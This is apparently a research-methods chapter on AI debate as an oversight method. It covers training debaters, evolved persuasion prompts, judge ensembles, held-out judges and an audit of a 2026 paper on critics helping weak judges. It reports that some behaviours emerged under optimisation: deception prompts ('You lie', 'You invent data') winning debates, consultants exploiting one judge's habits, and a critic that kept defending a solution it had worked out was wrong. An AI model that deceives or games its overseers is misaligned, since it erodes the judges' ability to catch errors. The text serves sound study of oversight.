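Training can push a model much further towards a judge's preferences than best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions against copies of itself. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had trained on human verdicts to make it better calibrated and less likely to agree with a lone consultant.

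The debates had two rounds. In each round, the debater in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. This produced four complete debates for the judge to score. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer across the debates that contained it. The researchers then trained the model towards the version of each speech with the higher reward.

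Their method, a variant of direct preference optimisation, also took into account how much better it was. If the rewards were *C*₁ and *C*₂, the model learned to prefer the first version with probability

logistic[7 × (*C*₁ − *C*₂)]

Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 80%, while 0.61 and 0.60 give about 52%, so the judge's slight preferences had little influence.

On 433 questions outside the training set, the debater's expected win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, although training never used the correct answers. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, and the judge sided with them in about half of cases, up from 36%, but its accuracy did not improve.

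| Protocol | What the judge reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One argument | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | One argument for each answer, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both arguments together | 75% |
| Debate | Both arguments and the replies | 77% |

Debate was only 2 points more accurate than double consultancy, and one-round debates, in which nobody can reply, were as accurate as two-round ones. Rebuttal therefore contributed little. Even the 2-point gap may come from training, because the double consultancies used models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

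Arnesen and colleagues also tested the arguments on a judge that had played no part in training, an ordinary version of GPT-4o. Across successive versions of each model, the win rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on the original judge. The trained consultants also took 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches from their first.

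The 0.98 correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o became more accurate or how large the effect was. Two judges' win rates can correlate almost perfectly even if one's rise from 31% to 67% and the other's from 45% to 55%. The two judges compared here are also related models from the same company and may favour similar things. Debate training almost doubled the number of quoted words, and both judges could have rewarded that for good or bad reasons.

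### Evolving debate prompts

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, optimised the debaters' prompts by a process like natural selection. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in debates on QuALITY questions, the researchers removed the worst half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the remaining prompts. The exception was a family of deliberately inept prompts, in which they kept the worst ones as a check.

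The experiment compared a persuasion goal, which scored a prompt on winning debates, with a truth goal, which scored pairs of prompts on whether the judge chose the correct answer. Reedi and colleagues then measured the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. The gap was smaller with the persuasion goal in 83% of conditions, by up to 13.94 points. The conditions covered three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and sets of 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions.

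Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition teaches more transferable reasoning. The winner's curse offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The truth goal selected prompts by their accuracy on the training questions, so luck on those questions directly raised the training score, whereas the persuasion goal selected prompts by a different measure. With three training questions, luck could easily produce a large gap between accuracy on the training questions and on new ones. Persuasion also often matched or beat the truth goal on new questions, which is the more important comparison. However, with 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, the truth goal had the smaller gap.

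For one model and ten questions, prompts with higher persuasion ratings also led to higher accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. The inept prompts probably strengthened that correlation, because they would rank last on any sensible measure. In an example run with 100 questions, deception prompts overtook rationality prompts as the highest-rated family in the last two generations. The starting prompts for deception included "You lie" and "You invent data". A judge who can't read the story is vulnerable to such tactics, and longer optimisation might have increased their advantage.

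The test questions were new, but every model came from the Qwen 2.5 family, so the results don't show whether the evolved prompts would help a judge from another family.

### Testing with a held-out judge

A held-out judge is not used to choose drafts, train debaters or tune prompts. The evaluator runs debates on the same questions with and without optimisation, freezes the transcripts, and gives both sets to the original judge and the held-out one. The evaluator should give both judges the same instructions and present the answers in both orders. The evaluator then compares each judge's change in accuracy, since a higher win rate shows only that the arguments are more persuasive.

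A smaller gain with the held-out judge has two possible explanations. The arguments may suit the original judge's habits, or the held-out judge may be less able to use good arguments. To tell these apart, the evaluator can add a third set of debates in which the held-out judge's model selects the drafts. That uses up the model's held-out status, so it should come after the main test. In this invented example, judge A is the original:

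| Who selected the drafts | Accuracy of judge A | Accuracy of judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 68% |
| A | 78% | 72% |
| B | 73% | 76% |

Optimising arguments for judge A raised A's accuracy by 8 points and judge B's by 4. B gained 8 points when its own model selected the drafts, so B can benefit from better arguments, and half of that gain seems to depend on matching the selector to the judge. If B had gained only 4 points from its own selections, B's limits as a judge would better explain why it gained less than A.

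B's 4-point gain is the better estimate of what optimisation would do for a new judge similar to B. A's 8-point gain still applies to someone who will always use A on similar questions, but it's a riskier basis for claims about the protocol. If B had gained nothing, A's improvement might have come from a tendency in A that happened to favour the truth on this dataset.

A gain that persists with judge B doesn't prove that the arguments contain better evidence, because A and B may share a bias. The evaluator can check for this by repeating the padding and quotation tests on B. A judge from another developer is more informative as B than a newer version of A, and human judges are better still if people will judge in practice.

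Small differences between gains are also hard to measure. If optimisation changes whether each judge is right on 20% of 400 questions, the standard error of each gain is about 2.2 points. If the two judges' changes are unrelated, the difference between their gains has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a drop from 8 points to 4 could be due to chance. Reducing that standard error to 2 points would take nearly 1,000 questions.

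### What a majority vote can add

A judge ensemble combines multiple verdicts, from one or more models, into a single verdict. This can make a protocol less dependent on one judge's biases, but only if the judges make different mistakes.

Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct majority verdict with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

Now suppose that all three judges are wrong together on 15% of questions. For each judge's overall accuracy to stay at 80%, it must also be wrong on 5.9% of the remaining questions. If these additional errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 1% of the remaining questions, and its overall accuracy is 84.2%. Adding more judges with the same shared errors cannot raise it above 85%.

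| Questions on which every judge is wrong | Majority of three | Limit with more judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent errors) | 89.6% | 100% |
| 6% | 88.4% | 94% |
| 15% | 84.2% | 85% |

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best judge. If one judge is 90% accurate, two are 70% accurate, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. An evaluator should therefore compare an ensemble with both the average judge and the best single judge, using separate questions to choose the best one.

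### Repeated votes from one model

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, which they report as a 19% reduction in errors. These figures imply that the error rate fell from about 21% to 17%. If three judges each had a 21% error rate and made their errors independently, their majority verdict would be wrong about 11% of the time.

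Using more than three votes did not improve results further. Repeated voting removes random variation, but if a model usually picks the wrong answer on a question, more votes make the wrong verdict more certain. The plateau suggests that this was true of roughly 17% of the questions.

In consultancy, majority voting lowered accuracy by up to 0.5 points. This can happen because voting strengthens the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. Suppose the judge agrees with 94% of honest consultants and 86% of dishonest ones, as estimated earlier, and its votes on each argument are independent. A majority of three votes would agree with 99% of the honest consultants and 95% of the dishonest ones, and accuracy would fall from 54% to about 52%.

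### Pooled human verdicts

People's mistakes overlapped less. In the main human experiment, four to eight people judged each question under each protocol, so Khan and colleagues could calculate how accurate a vote among them would have been. The best voting methods raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A majority vote of six independent judges, each 88% accurate, would be right 98.6% of the time, with ties broken at random.

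The best methods weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Suppose two judges are each 55% confident in answer A and a third is 95% confident in B. A simple majority chooses A, but adding the probabilities gives A 1.15 and B 1.85, so B wins. This works when confident judges are usually right, as they were in the human debates. The method is less promising with the model judges in the same study, which were overconfident.

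An accuracy of 95% to 98% means only one or two wrong answers out of 47 questions. Khan and colleagues tried four ways of combining the votes on those questions, so the best result may be partly luck. Combining votes also helped consultancy, but debate kept its lead.

It is unclear whether pooling verdicts corrects the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. The honest debater may miss an important passage in one debate and find it in another, in which case a second debate would help more than a second judge. An evaluator can separate the two effects by comparing several judges reading one debate with the same number of judges each reading a different debate on the same question.

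### Mixing model families

Models from different developers might be expected to make different mistakes. Two studies from 2026 suggest that they often make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten open-weight judges provided only as much independent evidence as 3.51 judges. A standard approximation for such an effective number is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

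where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5, and no number of judges with that correlation would be worth more than 4.8. Even a unanimous verdict from such a panel is weaker evidence than it appears.

Mixing models in a judge ensemble helps a little. Two Qwen judges whose training differed only in its random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In one dataset, model family clearly affected how closely the judges' errors matched, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

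*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports even less independence between judges. Adding judges beyond five made almost no difference, and the effective number of votes levelled off between 2.3 and 3.1, depending on the dataset. The panel did not meaningfully beat its best single judge.

Whether mixing families removes a bias depends on whether the families share it. Judges with opposite length biases could balance each other, but in a vote among all five judges tested by Soumik, the three that preferred padded answers would outvote the other two. Four of the five also strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. In a small comparison, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. GPT-4o was close to the human rate, but the other four would outvote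 it.

Shared errors in an oversight evaluation can also have causes outside the judges. If the answer key is wrong, good judges will all appear to make the same mistake. If they all read a debate in which the honest side missed the best evidence, they may all be misled. When most judges fail on the same questions, the evaluator should check the labels and transcripts before replacing any judges.

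### When judges discuss their verdicts

Judges can also confer instead of voting separately. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to do this on comparisons between chatbot answers. In one, a judge scored the answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge could revise them over three rounds. In the other, several models judged independently and a "meta-judge" read their verdicts, then either selected the best one or wrote its own.

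They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change that should not affect it, such as swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one of them, or claiming that most people preferred one. The table shows how discussion affected consistency after a swap on MT-Bench.

| Judge and critic | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with itself | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
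| GPT-4o-mini with itself | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with itself | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B with DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |

Ma and colleagues found that consistency fell for all the biases they tested, mostly in the first round, and that further discussion did not restore it. They conclude that debate amplifies bias. But their measure also falls if verdicts become less stable, and they encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could easily destabilise verdicts. To distinguish instability from bias, an evaluator would need to repeat the discussions without changing the answers and record which answer gained each time the verdict changed.

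Meta-judges did better, with overall consistency slightly lower than a single judge's, usually by no more than 2%. Larger pools improved consistency after a swap. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading those of four models, its consistency after a swap rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second dataset. But its consistency after one answer was lengthened fell from 78.9% to 76.8%, so a larger pool doesn't reduce every bias.

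The choice of critic also mattered. Ma and colleagues tested a critic with a modification designed to make it ignore the order of the answers. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench was 83.1%, compared with 64.8% when it debated a copy of itself. Adding the modified model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference.

These experiments measured the consistency of preferences between chatbot answers. A judge that always makes the same mistake would score 100% on consistency, so the experiments don't show how discussion affects accuracy in an oversight protocol. The arguments were also between judges, while debaters in an oversight protocol argue before a judge who decides alone.

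A designer could use a panel of judges to select or train arguments, which would make it harder for an argument to succeed by exploiting one judge's habits. Arguments could still exploit habits that most of the panel share, such as a preference for formatting. The final test would also need a judge from outside the panel, preferably from a model family that the panel didn't include, because the arguments would have been optimised for every panel member.

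## A worked audit of one reported gain

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the May 2026 paper by Elasky and colleagues, is a good subject for a full audit because its appendices include error counts, reruns and complete transcripts. Its main finding is that a critic makes some weak judges much better at spotting wrong solutions but doesn't help others.

In the protocol, a proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic reads the solution, reasons about it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it. The two then write speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds, and neither may change sides. A judge, which is a weaker model from the same family, decides whether the solution is correct.

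The critic could agree with the proposer, unlike the opponent in the 2024 open debates by Kenton and colleagues. It agreed on 68% to 82% of tasks, depending on the models, so nobody opposed the proposer in most of these debates.

The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution for two rounds without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also tested two shorter formats. In the first, which can be called solution-only judging, the judge sees the solution but no speeches. In the second, single-critique judging, the judge also sees the critic's initial assessment.

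They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce the correct new grid. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic can't help just by relaying text the judge can't see.

| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Gain in points (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy |
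|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B ("larger Qwen pair") | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B ("smaller Qwen pair") | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.6 |

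The first three gains remain significant after correction for the five comparisons. The last two results rule out large gains, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than about 3 points for gpt-oss or 5 for the smaller Qwen pair.

The critic helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Calculated from the published error counts, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell from about 61% in consultancy to 33% in debate for the larger Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from 70% to 47% for Opus. The Gemini comparison is less controlled because its consultancy and debate runs sometimes used different solutions.

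### The baseline and the metric

Open consultancy is a fairer baseline here than random consultancy. Accepting every solution would have been right 61% to 74% of the time, depending on the pair, and every judge was more accurate than that under consultancy, so the judges were doing more than always agreeing.

But open consultancy isn't always the strongest one-sided baseline, because a proposer's speeches can persuade a judge to accept a wrong solution. The June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added results on competition mathematics for the two Qwen pairs and gpt-oss. With gpt-oss, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, a gain of 6.4 points. Solution-only judging scored 0.750, so the judge did just as well without any speeches. For the larger Qwen pair, debate's gain on mathematics was 15.5 points over consultancy but 4.9 over solution-only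 judging.

The paper's three significant gains remain when debate is compared with the better of the two one-sided formats, and none shrinks by more than about a point. For gpt-oss on code, debate's small advantage almost disappears, since debate scored 0.791 and solution-only judging 0.789.

A commenter on the post objected to the metric, macro-F1, because it can favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly between "correct" and "incorrect", even if the judge is only guessing. A critic that sometimes disagrees could produce that balance without helping the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

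Elasky and colleagues replied with two calculations. First, for the larger Qwen pair on code, they calculated the macro-F1 of a judge who guesses but accepts solutions as often as the real judge did. It was 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so the balance of verdicts accounts for about one point of the 14. Second, they calculated Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions accepted plus the share of incorrect ones rejected, minus 1. Any judge who guesses scores zero on average. The gains that were significant in macro-F1 were also significant in J.

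The choice of metric still affects how large the benefit looks. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain is 14.0 points in macro-F1 but 7.6 points in accuracy, because only about a quarter of the solutions were wrong and macro-F1 gives them half the weight. That weighting makes sense if accepting a wrong solution is the main danger, but readers should see both numbers.

### The judge's prompt

The original judge prompt for code had four instructions that encouraged scepticism and checking. The judge had to trace the code on an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and lean towards accepting when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes invented a bug in correct code and overruled both debaters, so they removed the four instructions and had the judge read the same transcripts again. They also ran both prompts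 with Qwen3.5-122B, the debaters' own model, as the judge.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The gain shrank because consultancy improved, while debate stayed almost the same. About half of the original 14 points therefore came from a prompt that made the baseline worse. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. A prompt designed to make consultancy perform as well as possible might reduce the gain further.

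They suggest that the sceptical instructions led the smaller judge to overrule correct proposers, but this can explain at most about half of the improvement. In the original consultancy runs, the judge wrongly rejected a correct solution on only 3.5% of tasks, and removing all of those errors would raise macro-F1 by about 4 points. The simpler prompt must also have helped the judge to reject wrong solutions.

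With gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered the score in every format, and debate still had no significant advantage. Part of the drop may be due to how verdicts were formatted, because the software could read only 87% of debate verdicts, down from over 99%.

Elasky and colleagues did not rerun the Gemini, Opus or smaller Qwen pairs with the simpler prompt, so two of the three large gains were measured with only one judge prompt. If a different prompt halved those gains too, as the simpler one did for the larger Qwen pair, the remaining 7 or 8 points would be hard to distinguish from zero on 120 puzzles.

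### Computation and the value of rebuttals

A debate uses more computation than a consultancy, so the extra text might account for the gain. The paper's main control is a form of double consultancy, and its results are easy to misread. The main text says that doubling the computation does not close the gap with debate, then gives differences of +2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and −5.6 for the smaller one. Appendix E shows that these are double consultancy scores minus single consultancy scores, so neither number measures the gap between debate and double consultancy.

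For the larger pair, adding a second consultant (double consultancy) raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be due to chance. Debate scored 0.833, about 12 points higher than double consultancy under the original prompt, although the paper does not test that difference directly. For the smaller pair, double consultancy was significantly worse than single consultancy. Score differences are unreliable for that pair because the paper reports single consultancy's score as 0.694 in the appendix and 0.741 in the main results.

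This double consultancy also differs from the version described earlier, in which the judge hears a case for each answer. Here each consultant writes and defends its own solution, and the judge rules on both. Both consultants may make the same mistake, and neither is asked to find faults in the other's work. The control tests whether more one-sided argument helps, but not whether the judge benefits from hearing an objection.

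The token counts in Appendix K are better evidence that computation doesn't explain the gain. Single-critique judging uses less text than full consultancy but scores much higher.

| Pair | Tokens per task, consultancy | Tokens per task, single critique | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, single critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | 38,000 | 30,600 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| Gemini, logic | 59,100 | 43,400 | 0.766 | 0.896 |
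| Opus, logic | 89,600 | 57,200 | 0.615 | 0.761 |

These counts exclude the original solution, which the formats share, and some are estimates from small reruns. They still show that a critique can help without more total text, including on the logic puzzles, for which Elasky and colleagues left the computation control to future work.

In the same results, rebuttals added very little. For these three pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after a full debate as after a single critique on 94% to 99% of tasks. A team using this protocol could skip the rebuttals and save roughly half the tokens.

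A weaker judge might need the rebuttals, however. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge in their training experiment by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Letting the proposer reply to the critique kept this weaker judge more reliable during training and raised accuracy on held-out problems. Preliminary experiments with their standard judge had found no advantage.

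### Whether the judge checks or summarises

Elasky and colleagues wanted to know whether judges were checking the critic's claims or just repeating them. They had Claude Opus review transcripts and answer a set of questions, such as whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or relied on the debaters' statements.

For the logic puzzles, they reviewed every transcript. For code, they took about 20 transcripts of each kind of outcome (correct solutions accepted or rejected, and wrong solutions accepted or rejected) from the larger Qwen pair. They also reviewed the other two pairs on the same tasks. The published checking rates cover only cases where the judge reached the right verdict.

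The gpt-oss judge checked solutions in 82% of these cases in consultancy and 67% in solution-only judging. With a critic, the rate fell to 31% in full debate and 16% with a single critique. The rate for the smaller Qwen pair's judge fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The three judges that benefited from debate had rates between 78% and 100% in every format.

The fall for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error, but the review has several weaknesses:

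- The reviewer's instructions depended on whether the verdict was right, so it was not blind to the outcome.
- Nobody compared its scores with a human reviewer's.
- Elasky and colleagues added categories as they went along without reviewing the earlier transcripts again.
- Half of the sampled outcomes on code were errors by the larger Qwen pair's judge, which made the sample unusually hard.

It is also unclear how much the checking mattered. The gpt-oss judge was 82% accurate in consultancy and 83% accurate in debate, even though it checked far less often in debate. Its written checks may have done little to improve accuracy, or the critic's opinion may have made up for having fewer of them in debate.

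Comparing the judge with a rule that simply copies the critic gives a different picture. The accuracies below come from the published error rates.

| Pair | Accept every solution | Copy the critic | Judge in consultancy | Judge in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | 73.7% | 89.4% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| Gemini, logic | 62.5% | 90.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| Opus, logic | 60.5% | 78.2% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
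| gpt-oss, code | 67.7% | 79.8% | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 65.2% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

For the larger Qwen pair, copying the critic would have been slightly more accurate than using the judge. For Gemini and Opus, the judge added only one to three points. The judges' accuracy in debate is therefore weak evidence of independent checking, though this doesn't prove they were copying, since two careful reviewers would also often agree.

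Elasky and colleagues say in their post that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping". They report that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. They warn against comparing the pairs, because a better critic tends to fail only on harder questions. Even so, the judge that supposedly checked 98% of the time did badly when its critic was wrong, which is when checking matters most.

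The complete transcripts also contradict two of the paper's examples of the difference between checking and summarising. One is a programming problem about building a tree with a required total. The paper presents it as a success in which the critic pointed out that the code accepted impossible totals and the judge confirmed this. In the transcript, the critic agreed with the wrong solution, and the judge found a failing input itself.

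The critic had noticed the flaw. In its recorded reasoning, it works out the correct minimum, then decides to keep defending the solution because it was instructed to represent its position as correct. The proposer's next speech responds to this concern, so the critic's reasoning apparently reached the other participants. If it also reached the judge, the judge may have benefited from reasoning that the critic did not intend to share.

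The other example is meant to show the gpt-oss judge ignoring a valid objection. According to the paper, the judge invented a special case in the code for an input of zero, but the transcript shows that the code did contain it. The critic had attacked a different, simpler program and endorsed the same formula that the submitted program used. The judge was right to dismiss the objection but wrong to accept the formula, so the example shows a failure to check the solution rather than a judge ignoring good evidence.

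An evaluator could test more directly whether judges check counterexamples by replacing the genuine counterexample in some critiques with a false one of the same length and style. A judge who checks should accept the genuine counterexamples and reject the false ones. For code, the evaluator can run each counterexample to see whether it is genuine.

### The critic's advantage as a condition

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic has a "usable advantage". This means the critic must be better than the judge at classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and the judge must check the critic's claims. The debater models in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that alone wasn't enough.

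The first condition makes sense because, in the three pairs that improved, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that ends up about as good as its critic can gain only about as much as the critic was ahead to begin with.

The critic's advantage can be calculated from the published error rates as its macro-F1 minus that of the judge in solution-only judging.

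| Pair | Critic's advantage | Gain from a single critique | Gain of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | 19 | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini, logic | 18 | 17.7 | 14.0 |
| Opus, logic | 12 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 1 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss, code | −6 | −1.6 | 1.4 |

The advantage predicts the gain from a single critique very well, but it predicts the headline gain over consultancy less well. Opus has the smallest advantage of the three pairs that improved but the largest headline gain, because consultancy speeches also change the judge's score, and by different amounts in each pair.

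Five pairs are too few to establish the rule. A characteristic that had nothing to do with debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. If researchers looked at four unrelated characteristics, the chance that at least one would do so would be 34%. Both unsuccessful pairs failed both conditions, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. Both logic pairs improved, so the type of task might explain part of the pattern.

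Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a hypothesis. The rerun with a stronger judge supports the rule better than the comparison between pairs does, because the rerun changed the judge but kept the same transcripts. The critic's advantage over the judge shrank, and debate's gain fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

They recommend measuring the advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate. That is practical for code, but harder for the research plans and experimental designs they hope to supervise eventually, where labels are scarce.

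### Order, length and held-out tests

Elasky and colleagues do not report testing whether the order of speeches affects the judge. The judge always reads the critic's speech after the proposer's, so a preference for the last speaker would help the critic and might explain part of the judge's tendency to agree with the critic. A critique has to follow the solution, but the later speeches in each round are simultaneous, so an evaluator could swap their order in the existing transcripts.

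The experiment only partly controls for **length**. Every speech had a fixed budget, and the token counts rule out the total amount of text as the explanation for the gain. But nobody tested the effect of padding the critiques or checked whether longer solutions were more likely to be accepted.

The checks on quotations, answer options and concessions don't apply in their usual form, because there is no hidden text or fixed list of answers, and no critic is forced to defend a false answer. The nearest equivalent to a misleading quotation is a false trace of how the code runs. Critics wrongly rejected 3% to 11% of solutions on the programming tasks, often with such a trace.

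The check on the **answer key** is also partial. Elasky and colleagues rejected several datasets with unreliable labels and chose CodeContests+ for its improved tests, but they don't report an audit of the 976 problems like the one that produced BCB+.

The paper does not describe any held-out questions. In the post's comments, Elasky says that the team limited its prompt revisions to avoid overfitting, but doesn't say how many it made. The simpler judge prompt doesn't rule out overfitting either, since the team wrote it after studying errors on the same tasks.

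For **held-out tasks**, the paper's two kinds of task and the later mathematics results are useful, but each had its own prompts, so none tests a frozen protocol on a new task. The mathematics results also use final-answer grading, which the paper had rejected.

The rerun with Qwen3.5-122B is only a partial test of a **held-out judge**, because that model is as strong as the debaters and from the same family. The debaters weren't trained or selected to please a particular judge, so this check is less urgent than it was for best-of-N selection. A commenter pointed out that models from one family may understand each other's arguments unusually well and miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues promised to test pairs from different families.

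### A table of checks for reviewers

The last column applies the checks to the paper and the authors' later post.

| Check | Question for the reviewer | Result of this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Does the protocol beat open consultancy, judging without speeches and always agreeing? | Done |
| Metric | Does the gain hold when correct and incorrect answers count equally, and is plain accuracy also reported? | Done |
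| Judge's prompt | Does each gain survive a second reasonable prompt? | Partly done: two of five pairs |
| Computation | Does a baseline with as much text or computation close the gap? | Partly done |
| Order | Does the verdict change when the order of answers or speeches changes? | Not reported |
| Length | Does padding one side change the verdict? | Partly done: budgets and token counts only |
| Quotations | Does adding irrelevant quotations change the verdict? | Not applicable |
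| Answer options | Can a judge find the answer from the options alone? | Not applicable |
| Answer key | Has someone audited both the judge's apparent errors and its apparent successes? | Partly done |
| Concessions | How often does an agent give up an assigned answer? | Not applicable |
| Held-out questions | Did the final test use questions that played no part in tuning? | Not reported |
| Held-out tasks | Does the frozen protocol work on another kind of task? | Partly done |
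| Held-out judges | Does the gain hold with a judge from another model family? | Partly done: same family only |
| Checking by the judge | Does the judge reject false claims from its adviser, and does it beat copying the adviser? | Partly done |

After the audit, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. On programming problems and grid puzzles, one critique from a stronger model can help a weaker judge of the same family reject wrong solutions, if the critic is better than the judge at recognising them. For the larger Qwen pair, the best estimate of debate's gain over open consultancy is about 7 points of macro-F1. The Gemini and Opus gains of 14 and 16 points are promising but need to be tested with a second prompt. The evidence does not show that the judges check what the critic tells them, or that they would judge well if a critic tried to mislead them.
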